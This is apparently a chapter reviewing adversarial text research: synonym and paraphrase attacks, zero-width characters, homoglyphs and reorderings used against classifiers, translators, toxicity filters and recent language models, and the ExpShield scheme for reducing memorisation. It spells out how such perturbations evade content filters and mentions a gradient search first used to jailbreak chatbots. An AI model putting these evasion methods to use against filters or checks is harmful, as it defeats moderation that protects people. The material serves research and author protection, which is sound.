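*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) tries to get better replacements by having BERT suggest words that fit the context. It shows BERT the whole sentence, including the word it will replace, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT would suggest "dog" as readily as "cat". Even with the word in view, BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms, so for reviews the program filters out antonyms with a dictionary. On news articles averaging 885 words, the attack lowered a fake-news classifier's accuracy from 98 to 15.5 per cent by replacing 1.1 per cent of the words, or about ten per article. This is the best case for visible edits, because a reader could easily miss ten changed words in three pages.

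### Rephrased sentences

A program can also rewrite the whole sentence instead of changing individual words. Morris and colleagues describe two methods from earlier work. One paraphrases the sentence with machine translation, for example by translating it into another language and back. The other applies rules that replace one expression with an equivalent one. With both, the attacker generates alternatives, submits them to the classifier and keeps one that it misclassifies.

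A good paraphrase has no misspellings or broken grammar, so a reader can only notice the style. Morris and colleagues give the example of changing Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" The meaning is close to the original, but "gonna" was not recorded until 1806, and the change lengthens the line from ten syllables to twelve, which spoils the metre. Whether readers notice such a change depends on the context. Morris and colleagues point out that a sentence that passes in a small child's homework may look suspicious in an academic paper.

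### What judges said when researchers asked them

Most of these attacks had been checked by only a few people. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, a 2023 survey by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, reports that the original study of TextFooler used two human judges and the BERT-Attack study used three. Morris and colleagues argue that asking judges how "similar" two sentences are makes an attack seem more successful than it is, because sentences that share most of their words look similar even when their meanings differ.

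Morris and colleagues therefore tested more exactly whether TextFooler and GeneticAttack, their name for the synonym program of Alzantot and colleagues, preserve a text's meaning. For each attack and each collection of reviews, they drew 100 successful examples and had ten paid judges assess each one. The judges saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The researchers wanted an average of at least 4, which stood for "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. An automatic grammar checker found that 50 per cent of TextFooler's texts and 32 per cent of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals.

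In a separate test, the judges saw short film reviews one at a time and guessed whether each was real or computer-altered. They labelled 57 per cent of the reviews altered by TextFooler and 19 per cent of the originals as computer-altered.

The researchers then rebuilt TextFooler with stricter limits. They used human ratings to find the minimum similarity at which people agreed that two words, or two sentences, meant the same thing, and they rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. The minimum similarity for word vectors rose to 0.9, from 0.7 according to Jin and colleagues or 0.5 according to Morris and colleagues. The table shows the effect on the attack against BERT.

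| Texts | Attack success before | Attack success after | Meaning score before | Meaning score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Reviews of businesses (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | no rating | no rating |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | no rating | no rating |

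The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in the attack's success. When the researchers removed it and kept the other two limits, the success rate on short film reviews rose from 10.6 to 52.9 per cent, whereas removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6. Most of TextFooler's apparent success had come from replacing words with others that did not mean the same. The changes in the attacks that still worked were often very small. BERT's classification of "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed from negative to positive when "film" became "films". Judges now told altered reviews from real ones with 58.8 per cent accuracy, down from 69.2, where guessing would give 50.

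Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a larger study, with 378 participants, nine word-replacement attacks and more than 3,000 texts from three collections of reviews. Each participant first judged five altered and five original texts, one at a time and without knowing which were which. They then looked at four more altered texts, knowing how many words had changed, and finally compared those four with their originals.

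Participants judged 60 per cent of the altered texts and 21 per cent of the originals to be computer-altered. These figures are close to those of Morris and colleagues, although the participants and most of the attacks were different. Participants suspected 61.5 per cent of TextFooler's texts and 63.9 per cent of BERT-Attack's, so BERT's context-based suggestions did not make the changes harder to notice. When participants suspected a text, they identified 45 per cent of the altered words, or 52 per cent when they knew the number of changes.

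The alterations also affected the meaning. Participants judging whether reviews were positive or negative mislabelled 28 per cent of the altered reviews and 11 per cent of the originals, so the alterations raised the error rate by about 17 percentage points.

Bad grammar was a poor clue that a text had been altered. Participants who saw grammatical errors in an altered text called it computer-altered 45 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for those who saw none, perhaps because people expect other people to make mistakes. Unclear meaning was a much better clue. Participants suspected 87 per cent of the altered texts they rated "not clear" and 25.5 per cent of those they rated "very clear".

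The participants knew that some texts were altered, which probably made them more watchful than ordinary readers. All the texts were reviews of at most 50 words, so the study does not cover the long articles in which BERT-Attack needed only ten replacements. Texts from HydraText, another synonym program, fared better in a smaller study, *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021). Five film fans gave them an average score between "not sure" and "more like human-written". Five volunteers are too few to overturn the larger studies, but a more careful program's changes may well be harder to detect than those that Dyrmishi and colleagues tested.

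### How newer language models cope

The figures for DeepWordBug, TextFooler and BERT-Attack date from when classifiers were small and many took whole words as input. The tokenisers of current language models split a misspelling such as "herat" into known pieces instead of replacing it with a single "unknown" token, and the models' training data contains many misspellings.

Language models have had mixed results in recent tests of misspelled text. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), reviewing earlier tests, identifies GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, as the most resilient and close to human ability. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which an error as small as "libarary" for "library" significantly lowered the performance of small and large models, although larger models coped somewhat better. *Evaluating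 Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) describes tests with typing errors that were generated from the keyboard layouts of different languages and checked by people for realism. Small and large models both did noticeably worse on the altered text, and giving them more worked examples did not help.

A drop in a model's score is also only one measure of an edit's effect. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) argues that two edits can change the output by similar amounts while disrupting different parts of the model, so it compares the effects of typos, word substitutions and other edits inside GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

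These results are only indirect evidence for a writer, because they concern a finished model answering a question that contains typos, while the writer wants a model to learn less from a chapter during training. They do suggest that a few misspellings seldom make a text unreadable to a large model. If the effect grows with the number of misspellings, as it did for the older classifiers, a writer who wanted a stronger effect would have to add more, and readers would see them.

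### What visible edits cost an author

A spammer's email succeeds if it passes the filter and the recipient still understands the offer, so an odd word does him little harm. Readers may even accept changes they know about. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who distributes illegal copies of a PDF, whose readers know that the file has changed and do not care as long as the meaning survives. A novelist, however, wants to protect her exact words. If a program changes "riveting" to "baffling" to keep her text out of a model, it makes the kind of change she would object to from a careless editor.

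The spammer can also choose his texts. A success rate of 10 per cent under strict rules may be enough for someone who sends thousands of messages and discards the failures, but the novelist needs every page to work. The spammer can test his edits on a model too, as TextFooler did when it queried BERT an average of 1,134 times for each long film review. The novelist cannot query a model that a company will train next year, and she can publish the chapter only once.

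Even a low rate of change adds up over a book. BERT-Attack replaced 4.4 per cent of the words in long film reviews. In a novel of 90,000 words that would be about 4,000 replacements, with no evidence that they would protect it. Suppose that a reader notices only one replacement in ten, far fewer than the 45 per cent that participants found in texts they suspected. The chance that she notices at least one of 29 replacements is then

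$$1-0.9^{29}\approx 0.95$$

if each is equally easy to notice. At BERT-Attack's rate she reaches the 29th after about 660 words, or roughly two pages.

A good paraphrase preserves the meaning, and readers who don't have the original may not notice the change. This is fine for a washing machine manual, whose readers only want the instructions. But people read fiction, poetry and much journalism partly for the wording, so a paraphrase gives them a worse, or at least different, text even if they don't notice. The author, her editor and anyone who quotes her will know that it is different.

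In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, the owner publishes an altered text so that a model trained on it predicts the original badly. If the novelist publishes only a fluent paraphrase of her chapter, a model can learn it like any other fluent prose, including the plot and characters, which the paraphrase preserves by design. The model may well predict her original wording badly, but only because she has not published it. Publishing nothing would have had the same effect, and people now know the paraphrase as her book.

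## How zero-width characters change what a model receives

A zero-width space leaves every word of a chapter as the author wrote it, so it avoids the main drawback of synonyms and misspellings. But a word containing a hidden character no longer matches its entry in the tokeniser's vocabulary. The kind of tokeniser determines what the model receives instead.

### One word becomes four tokens

GPT-2 has a token for the whole word "language", number 16129. If a zero-width space sits between "lang" and "uage", the screen still shows "language", but the tokeniser produces 17204, 9525, 84 and 496, which stand for "lang", the zero-width space, "u" and "age".

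These pieces come from the way OpenAI built the list of tokens. The list started with 256 tokens, one for each possible byte. A program then found the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurred most often in a large collection of web text and added a token for that pair. It did this 50,000 times. One further token marks the end of a text. To process new text, the tokeniser starts from single bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. The word "language" is common enough that its eight bytes merge into one token.

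Two pieces can merge only if they are adjacent. The zero-width space puts three bytes between the g and the u of "language", and GPT-2's tokeniser also cuts the text wherever a run of letters ends, so it handles "lang" and "uage" separately. "lang" has its own token, but "uage" is split into "u" and "age". The zero-width space's bytes merge into the single token 9525, so they must have occurred together fairly often in the web text used to build the list. A rarer hidden character with no token of its own becomes several byte tokens.

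The model now looks up four vectors instead of one. The vector for "age" reflects what the model learned from "age" as a word and as a part of other words, most of them unrelated to language. Later stages of the model combine information from neighbouring tokens, so the model may still identify the word the fragments belong to, but only from context.

The effect of a hidden character depends on its position. In "the language", a zero-width space directly after "the" leaves both words whole and adds one token. If it comes after the ordinary space, the tokeniser can no longer attach that space to "language". This changes the word's token, because GPT-2 has different tokens for a word with and without a space in front. A zero-width space inside a word splits the word. Newer models have similar tokenisers. According to *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), zero-width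 spaces and homoglyphs change many of the tokens received by Falcon, a family of open models, even when the text looks much the same.

### Word lists, characters and WordPiece

Older systems that use a list of whole words treat a word broken up by hidden characters like a misspelling. Pajola and Conti give the example "I hate this album" with hidden characters inside "hate". The model receives "I", "unknown", "this" and "album". Some systems drop the unfamiliar word instead, which leaves "I this album". If every word contained a hidden character, such a system could end up with an empty sentence.

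A system that works letter by letter loses less. If it marks unfamiliar characters as unknown, the model receives h, a, t and e with "unknown" tokens in between. If it drops them, the model receives the original text, so the hidden characters have no effect.

WordPiece, the method in Google's BERT, also builds words from pieces, but its list has no bytes to fall back on. It takes the longest piece that matches the start of a word, then the longest that matches what follows. If nothing matches, the whole word becomes "unknown". Zero-width characters seldom cause this, because the tokeniser Google published with BERT deletes control and format characters before it looks for pieces. Other subword systems keep the fragments on both sides of a hidden character and mark only that character as unknown.

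| Tokeniser | What it makes of "lang" + U+200B + "uage" |
|---|---|
| Word list that marks unknown words | One "unknown" token |
| Word list that drops unknown words | Nothing |
| Character list that marks unknown characters | Eight letters and one "unknown" token |
| Character list that drops unknown characters | Eight letters, as in the original |
| WordPiece with Google's cleaning step | "language", as in the original |
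| Subword list without bytes | Fragments of the word around an "unknown" token |
| GPT-2's byte-level list | "lang", the zero-width space, "u", "age" |

Pajola and Conti tested word lists and character lists by training small classifiers to tell positive from negative tweets. They then took about 75,000 negative tweets, found the negative words with VaderSentiment, a free sentiment tool, and hid zero-width characters in those words. One version of each tweet had a single hidden character in the middle of each negative word, and the other had one between each pair of adjacent letters.

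A neural network that used a word list and dropped unknown words classified 7 per cent of the original tweets as positive. With one hidden character in each negative word, it classified 38 per cent as positive. Adding more characters did not raise the figure further (it was 37 per cent), because one is enough to make the network drop the whole word. A letter-by-letter network that marked unknown characters classified 8 per cent of the original tweets as positive, 13 per cent with one hidden character per negative word and 21 per cent with many, because each extra character added noise. A letter-by-letter network that dropped unknown characters classified about 5 per cent of the original tweets as positive and 4 per cent of both altered versions.

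### Twelve commercial services in 2021

Pajola and Conti then applied the same two treatments to 1,094 hateful sentences and sent them to 12 text services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They had no access to the models and did not choose positions by trial and error, so anyone with a short program could have done the same. The table gives the median score for each service. For the translators and IBM's Tone Analyzer, the score measures how closely the results for the altered and original sentences agree, so 1 means no change.

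| Service | Score | Original | One hidden character per negative word | One between every two letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | Toxicity | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | Offensiveness | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Amazon Comprehend | Negativity | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google Cloud Natural Language | Negativity | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| IBM Natural Language Understanding | Negativity | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
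| Microsoft Text Analytics | Negativity | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| IBM Tone Analyzer | Same emotions found | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Amazon Translate | Same translation | 1 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| IBM Language Translator | Same translation | 1 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| Google Translation | Same translation | 1 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Microsoft Translator | Same translation | 1 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

The twelfth service, IBM's Personality Insights, estimates a writer's personality from a body of text, so it gave one result for each version of the whole collection. Adding one hidden character per negative word changed its estimates of openness and conscientiousness, and the heavier treatment pushed all five trait estimates close to zero.

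Only Amazon Comprehend was unaffected. Pajola and Conti count three more services as fairly resistant (Perspective, Content Moderator and Amazon Translate) and the other eight as badly affected. Perspective and Content Moderator, which detect hateful language, may have done well because their makers expected messy text from forums and social networks. IBM's services mostly did worse as the number of hidden characters rose, as the letter-by-letter network did. The researchers could only guess at the tokenisers behind the services, and they found no good explanation for the differences between the translators.

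The medians do not show how many sentences got past a filter. A toxicity score of 0.84 is still high, and an operator who blocks everything above 0.8 would have caught the typical altered sentence. Hidden characters can make a sentence look less negative, but the sender cannot use them to choose what a translator will produce. The researchers had informed all four companies by the time they submitted the paper, so the figures describe the services as they were then.

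### Four kinds of hidden change

Boucher and colleagues studied a wider class of changes in the same year and searched for the most harmful positions. They call a change to a text's encoding imperceptible if standard display software shows the text exactly as before, or if the difference is too slight for an average reader to notice in common fonts. They checked which characters were invisible in Unifont, a free font that covers most of Unicode, but the result can differ in other software. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports a test of 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a plain data file. Only 130 were invisible in all three, and some of these may show up in other programs.

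This definition covers four classes of change. The first is invisible characters, for which Boucher and colleagues used the zero-width space, non-joiner and joiner. The second is homoglyphs, such as the Cyrillic а. If the tokeniser's vocabulary includes that character, the model receives a vector learned mostly from Russian and other Cyrillic text; otherwise, the tokeniser may mark the whole token as unknown. Whether two characters look alike depends on the font, and the researchers took their pairs from a list that the Unicode Consortium publishes.

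Reorderings are the third class. In one example, the screen shows "Send money to account 1234", but the file contains the right-to-left control U+202E followed by 4321. A model translating this into French processes the characters in their stored order, so its translation gives the account number as 4321. By nesting such controls, a program can store a string of *n* characters in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways that all look the same, or eight ways for a four-digit number.

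Deletions, the fourth class, consist of an extra character followed by a backspace, which hides the character from the reader but not from the model. In one example, a few such pairs lowered a filter's toxicity estimate for "You are a coward and a fool" from 96.8 to 8.2 per cent. Deletions are harder to use on a web page or in an email than the other three classes, because most systems don't copy deleted text to the clipboard, so the attacker usually has to send the stored bytes to the model directly.

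### Searching without access to the model

HotFlip, the character-swapping method from 2017, needs the model's gradients. Boucher and colleagues needed only its output, and they searched with differential evolution, which improves a group of candidates by combining them. Each candidate is a list of numbers that say which hidden characters to insert and where. The program starts with 32 random candidates. For each one, it picks three others, *a*, *b* and *c*, and replaces some of the candidate's numbers by

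$$\hat p_k = a_k + F\,(b_k - c_k)$$

where *k* is the position in the list and *F* is a fixed factor that controls the size of the steps. If the new candidate does more damage than the old one, it takes the old one's place. For a translation, the damage is the edit distance between the model's output for the altered sentence and its output for the original. The program stops after at most ten rounds and keeps the best candidate. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer can score candidates by their distance from that answer, and one who wants to slow the service down can score them by running time.

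The researchers limited each attack to a budget of 0 to 5 changes. One change is one invisible character, one homoglyph, one swap of neighbouring characters or one character paired with a backspace. The budgets are not quite comparable across attack classes, because a swap takes ten control characters while a zero-width space is one character.

The researchers tested five open models: Facebook's English-French translator and its model for comparing sentences, IBM's toxicity filter, and two models from the HuggingFace library, one for finding names and one for recognising emotions. They also tested three commercial systems: Google Translate, Microsoft's translator on Azure, and Google Perspective. Finding one altered sentence for the Facebook translator took about seven minutes. Because the commercial translators charged for use, the researchers tried only 20 sentences on each and stopped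 the search after three rounds.

### Results by class

Invisible characters worked well against the translation models. Inserting one zero-width joiner after the "a" in "about" made Facebook's model translate "And I think about my father" into a French sentence meaning roughly "And I think it is the end of the road for my father". The French contains the phrase "bout de course", so the model probably processed "bout" as a separate fragment. With two hidden characters, one of them between "fat" and "her", the translation included "ma masse adipeuse", meaning "my body fat". With three, it was about confusing one person's soul with another's, and with four and five it mostly repeated the words "parent" and "Et".

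Boucher and colleagues scored the translations with BLEU, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. The scores for budgets from 0 to 5 were 100, 19.3, 12.4, 1.9, 1.9 and 0.9. These scores are for one short sentence, with the hidden characters in the worst places the search could find. The same number of characters in random places would normally lower the score less.

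Invisible characters also disrupted sentence comparison, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. For the pair "Oh, what a fool I feel!" and "I am beyond proud.", the model's confidence that the sentences contradict each other fell from 99.8 per cent to 0.3 per cent after the researchers put five zero-width spaces in the first sentence.

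Invisible characters had no effect on three of the eight models: IBM's toxicity filter and the two HuggingFace models. The researchers suggest that either the training data contained such characters or the tokeniser ignored them, and think the second more likely for IBM's filter. The two HuggingFace models support the tokeniser explanation. One is a version of BERT and the other is DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from it, and the standard tokeniser for this family deletes zero-width characters before the text reaches the model.

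The other three classes (homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions) harmed all eight models and reduced the performance of IBM's filter by up to 75 per cent. With a budget of 5, the best attack on the name-finding model produced the attacker's chosen wrong label in 90.2 per cent of cases, and the best attack on the emotion model did so in 79.2 per cent. For sentence comparison the figure was 80 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent expected from unchanged text, since there are three possible answers. It was 79.6 per cent when the attacker saw only the model's answer and not its probabilities. Reorderings moved translations furthest from the original and slowed the translator most.

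Altered sentences that worked against Google's translator often worked against Microsoft's too, and vice versa. A writer would have to rely on this kind of transfer against a future model, but the evidence for it is thin because it comes from 20 sentences per service and two translators from the same period.

Boucher and colleagues also compared their changes with visible attacks, including TextBugger and DeepWordBug, on Facebook's sentence-comparison model. With a budget of 10, hidden changes worked about as well as the visible ones, and an attacker can raise the budget without the reader noticing. The remedies they tested stopped every invisible-character attack on Facebook's translator, so attackers have this advantage only when nobody cleans the text.

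They found a similar weakness in web search. During their first tests, they searched Google for "The meaning of life" with 250 zero-width joiners hidden in the phrase, and it returned no results. Search engines compare a query with the text in their index, and the altered query no longer matched any page. Likewise, if a page's words contain hidden characters when the search engine indexes it, an ordinary query may not find it. A follow-up by Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, *Boosting Big Brother*, reported successful attacks of this kind on Google, Bing and one open-source search engine.

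The sentence-comparison result comes from a model based on RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019, and the empty search page comes from a search engine as it worked around 2021. Neither is a good guide to how a large language model handles the same characters today.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

The best evidence on newer language models comes from attempts to stop cheating in online exams. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted one, two or three hidden characters after every visible character of an exam problem, so that a candidate who copies the problem into a chatbot also copies the hidden characters. These were variation selectors, 256 characters that normally choose between versions of a glyph and are otherwise invisible. With one selector after each letter, "the" becomes six tokens, one for each letter and one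 for each selector.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. "Reasoning" means the model writes out a long chain of working before it answers.

| Model | Original | 1 hidden character per visible one | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
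| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 66.3 | 34.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Within a family, larger models did better, and reasoning usually helped. Size alone does not explain the differences between families, because Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, did far worse than Qwen3 with 30 billion. The pattern was similar on problems from a Chinese programming contest, where DeepSeek-Reasoner's score fell from 60.8 to 40.8 under the heaviest treatment and Qwen3-30B's score with reasoning fell from 53.2 to 0.8.

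Hidden characters break up words and add meaningless tokens to the input. Zhuo and colleagues measured the first effect separately by giving models the problems split into single letters, with no hidden characters. Qwen3-32B fell only from 95.6 to 93.0 per cent, and Llama 3.1-70B from 93.6 to 88.3. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 58.9 to 24.0. For Llama 3.1-70B, the broken words account for about 5 points of the loss, and the remaining 78 came with the hidden characters. Splitting a word such as "language" therefore seems to be a minor problem for a large model.

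The kind of noise mattered too. With the same variation selector inserted everywhere, Qwen3-30B still answered 67.1 per cent of problems correctly, but with selectors drawn at random from all 256, it answered only 2.2 per cent correctly. Scattering only U+200B through a page is closer to the first case, although a zero-width space may not have the same effect as a variation selector. Visible asterisks between the letters did more harm than one repeated selector, and about as much as the random selectors.

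Qwen3-30B often wrote out the problem without the noise before solving it, and it performed better when it did. It wrote "the" as a single token, whereas a program that skipped every second character would have produced t, h and e. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that the model learns to concentrate on the visible letters as the text passes through its layers. Some of its internal components did give most weight to those letters, but the researchers regard their explanation as a hypothesis.

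A user can improve a model's accuracy on treated text by changing the prompt. Telling Qwen3-30B to remove the meaningless characters first raised its accuracy without reasoning from 43.4 to 66.0 per cent, and one worked example raised it to 78.8. But when the researchers put a long, irrelevant passage before each problem and treated the whole text in the same way, the model's accuracy with reasoning fell from 57.5 to 22.3 per cent. The same passage without hidden characters made no difference. So a treated chapter may be harder for a model to follow than a short treated exam question.

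### A few characters in a page

All of these treatments are very dense. In the lightest one, the program randomly inserted either one selector or none after each character, so about half the characters had one. Qwen3-30B with reasoning then answered 75.6 per cent of problems correctly. A 500-character problem would contain about 250 selectors, more than 80 times as many as a text with three zero-width spaces. Since the loss shrinks as the hidden characters become fewer, three of them probably have little effect on how well a large model understands ordinary prose. This is an inference, because none of these experiments used so few. A hidden character inside a name or a number might still have more effect than its share of the text suggests. The models in the table are also older than the strongest ones of autumn 2026.

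In 2021, a single joiner ruined a sentence for Facebook's translator, but a selector after every character lowered DeepSeek-Reasoner's score by only about 6 points. The newer model is much larger and has seen far more text, and its tokeniser can probably fall back on bytes, whereas the older system had only an "unknown" token. The experiments do not separate these causes.

Specialised programs remain easier to disrupt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *DETECTRL-X* that programs for detecting AI-written text become much less accurate after small alterations, including zero-width insertions. Large models also cope with many homoglyphs, but not all. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that most popular models recognise the usual look-alikes and restore the normal character. Its method for protecting exam questions is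 therefore to ask the models about each look-alike and use only those they fail to recognise, such as a version of the digit 7 that Google's Gemini could not identify.

A model that understands a text despite hidden characters may not ignore them. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) compared five leading models on text containing invisible characters and found that they can pick up the hidden content, and that models from OpenAI and Anthropic respond to different kinds of characters. The model receives the tokens for the hidden characters along with the rest, and whether they change its answer depends on both the model and the characters. An author who hides such characters in a chapter cannot count on them to stop a large model from reading it.

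## Zero-width characters as protection for writers

A model that can read a chapter full of hidden characters may still fail to memorise it. The model memorises text during training, when its parameters change to fit the tokens in the file, not when it reads a chapter afterwards. ExpShield, which Liu and colleagues designed for people who publish on the web, uses hidden text to interfere with memorising.

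### What ExpShield tries to prevent

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word. ExpShield aims to make this less likely for a particular text, which the owner alters before putting it online. It does not hide the text's subject or style, so a model can still learn from a protected novel how the novelist builds a scene. It therefore does little for a novelist who fears imitation, whereas Glaze, a tool for artists, addresses style directly. ExpShield is more useful to someone who fears that a chatbot will reproduce her chapters or her published conversation with a doctor.

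ExpShield suits only original material that few other sites have copied, since a model can memorise an unprotected copy just as well.

Liu and colleagues judge a protection by what an attacker can do with the trained model. One kind of attacker holds a text and guesses whether the training data contained it. The attacker's advantage is twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one, so it is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. The text's owner wants to minimize this advantage, but she may only add to her text, within the budget *b*.

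In the experiments, *b* limits the number of edits per token of the original. The main tests used *b* = 0.4 and *b* = 1, which allow up to about 400 and 1,000 insertions in a page of 1,000 tokens. Both limits are far larger than the three or five hidden characters that broke translation systems in 2021.

An owner cannot solve this problem exactly, because she doesn't know which model will train on her page, with what other data, or with what settings. ExpShield uses a small public model, GPT-2, in place of the unknown one to decide where the hidden material should go.

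### Counting an attacker's guesses

To compare protections, Liu and colleagues needed a number for how much training exposes a single text. They imagine an attacker who has a long list of candidate texts, one of which is the secret, and who tries them in order of the model's loss, starting with the text that the model predicts best. The exposure of a text *x* is

$$E_\theta(x)=\ln\frac{|\mathcal D|}{\mathrm{rank}_\theta(x)}$$

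where |𝒟| is the number of candidates and the rank is the position of *x* in the attacker's order. A text in first place has the highest exposure, and a text in last place has an exposure of 0.

Exposure alone would be misleading, because a page of stock phrases ranks high in any model, including one that has never met it. The measure therefore subtracts the exposure under a second model, trained in the same way on everything except *x*. Liu and colleagues call the difference instance exploitation:

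$$\mathrm{Ex}(x)=E_\theta(x)-E_{\theta_{\setminus x}}(x)=\ln\frac{\mathrm{rank}_{\theta_{\setminus x}}(x)}{\mathrm{rank}_\theta(x)}$$

Suppose the model that never trained on a chapter ranks it 2,000th among 10,000 candidates, and the model that did ranks it 20th. The exposures are about 1.6 and 6.2, and the exploitation is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. Training on the chapter has made the attacker's search 100 times shorter. If the two ranks are equal, the exploitation is 0, and the owner is no worse off than if the company had left her chapter out. Liu and colleagues call a protection perfect if the exploitation is 0 or below for every text.

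Training a separate comparison model for each text would take too long, so they trained one model without any of the protected texts and used it as the comparison for every text. They also estimated the ranks from a curve fitted to a sample of losses. The resulting figures are approximate and become less accurate when much of the training data is protected.

Differential privacy is a way of training that adds noise to limit how much any one text can affect a model. If a trainer uses it with a privacy limit of ε, no text's exploitation under this measure can exceed ε, apart from a small stated chance of failure. ExpShield offers no such guarantee, so the evidence for it comes from experiments.

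### Words that are hard to predict

The choice of where to put hidden characters is based on an idea about how models memorise text. During training, the tokens a model finds hardest to predict, such as an unusual surname or an unexpected adjective, add most to the loss, so learning them can reduce it most. Liu and colleagues propose that a model memorises a text mainly through these tokens, which they call memorisation triggers.

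A writer can find the triggers by running GPT-2 over her text and marking the tokens to which it gives the lowest probabilities. These tokens were largely the same across models of several sizes from three families (GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM). This matters because she has to choose her triggers with a small free model and hope that a much larger one also gives them low probabilities.

To test the idea, Liu and colleagues took some training texts, deleted the 40 per cent of tokens that were hardest to predict, and measured how well an attacker could recognise the texts. They report the result as an AUC, the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a randomly chosen training text than to a randomly chosen text the model never saw. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deleting these triggers lowered the AUC of a simple loss-based attack from 0.79 to 0.57. Deleting a random 40 per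 cent of tokens lowered it to 0.62, so most of the effect came from removing that much text, regardless of which tokens were removed. The triggers mattered more against MinK, an attack that uses only the least predictable tokens. Deleting them lowered its AUC from 0.83 to 0.56, while deleting random tokens lowered it only to 0.68.

### From random words to split words

Liu and colleagues built several versions of ExpShield, most of which do not use zero-width characters. They add ordinary tokens to the page's source code and hide them with the page's styling. The simplest version, UDP, puts random tokens at regular intervals. UNP puts them at random places, which works better because a model can learn to ignore a regular pattern. TP puts random tokens directly before the triggers. TP-P uses the same places but fills each with the token to which GPT-2 assigns the lowest probability there.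 These fillers divert some of the training from the author's unusual words.

TP-OP chooses its fillers with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a token search first used to make chatbots answer forbidden requests. It can look for fillers that are hard to predict, or ones that make the next original word easy to predict. In one comparison, the second option gave the lowest AUC, 0.782, against 0.888 for unprotected text and 0.881 for random insertions at random places. Liu and colleagues explain that the model comes to rely on the hidden filler to predict the trigger. The original text has no filler, so what the model learned doesn't help it predict that text.

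The version that uses zero-width characters is TP-OOV ("targeted perturbation" with "out-of-vocabulary" tokens). It finds the triggers with GPT-2 and then breaks each one up with randomly chosen invisible characters, within the budget. A word that was one token becomes several, as with "language" in GPT-2.

Training on the unprotected text raises the probability of the token "language" after the words that come before it. In the protected text, a zero-width space splits the word, so training instead raises the probability of "lang", then of the zero-width space, then of "u". When an attacker later tests the original sentence, the loss at that position should stay high because the model was not trained to predict "language" there. Words that GPT-2 predicts easily remain whole, so the choice of triggers matters when the budget is small.

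TP-OOV++ combines splitting with the search, which then picks the hidden character for each place. Because the search is slow for each text, Liu and colleagues tested TP-OOV++ only on the 20 most exposed texts in a collection, with budgets as low as 0.01. For the most exposed text, it lowered exploitation more than random hidden characters did.

### How well attackers still recognise the texts

Liu and colleagues tested the versions by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller collection. The collections were Patient (conversations between doctors and patients), the emails of 150 people at the energy company Enron, and CC-News (news articles from 2016 to 2019). They ran four attacks on every model and recorded the highest AUC. The attacks used the plain loss, the loss compared with that of a reference model, MinK, and the loss divided by the compressed size of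 the text.

| Protection | Patient, GPT-2 | Enron, OPT-350M | Patient, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.888 | 0.997 | 0.986 |
| UDP, *b* = 0.4 | 0.771 | 0.994 | 0.861 |
| UNP, *b* = 0.4 | 0.695 | 0.986 | 0.852 |
| TP, *b* = 0.4 | 0.686 | 0.979 | 0.856 |
| TP-P, *b* = 0.4 | 0.682 | 0.989 | 0.793 |
| TP-OOV, *b* = 0.4 | 0.594 | 0.892 | 0.753 |
| TP-OOV, *b* = 1 | 0.590 | 0.684 | 0.630 |

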